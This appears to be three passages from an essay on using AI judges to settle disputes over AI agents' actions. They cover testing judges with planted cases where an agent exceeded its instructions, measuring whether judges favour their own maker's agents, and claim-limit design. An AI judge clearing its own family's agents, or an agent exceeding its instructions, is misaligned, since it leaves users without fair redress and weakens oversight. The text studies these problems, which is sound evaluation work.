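Planted cases are worth using because they test whether a model wrongly clears an agent. A tester could write 120 disputes in which an agent clearly exceeded its instructions, and give the same records to the agent's own model and to several others. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 119 paired observations were enough to detect a fairly small difference in scores. If the agent's own model cleared the agent far more often than the others did, it should not judge that agent. If all the models cleared it, the forum would need a person to judge instead.

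A test of whether a judge favours its own maker's agents has to compare different judges on the same agents. Suppose a judge clears its own maker's agents in 80 per cent of cases and other agents in 60 per cent. The gap may only mean that its maker's agents are better. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the equivalent comparison made the Qwen judge look strongly biased, largely because Qwen's answers were good, and made the Yi judge look almost neutral because Yi's were weak. When they compared all the judges on the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges showed the same bias.

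ADRP's $1,000 limit does little about repeated mistakes, because the 100,000 claims of $60 would all fall below it despite totaling $6 million. The limit should therefore also depend on how many claims concern the same fault. A forum could have people decide the first 20 claims about any newly reported fault, at a cost of $4,000, and let AI judges apply those rulings to the rest. A bakery owner whose order differed in some important way could still ask for a human judge, but she would not have to be the first to persuade an AI judge that it had made the same mistake as the agent.
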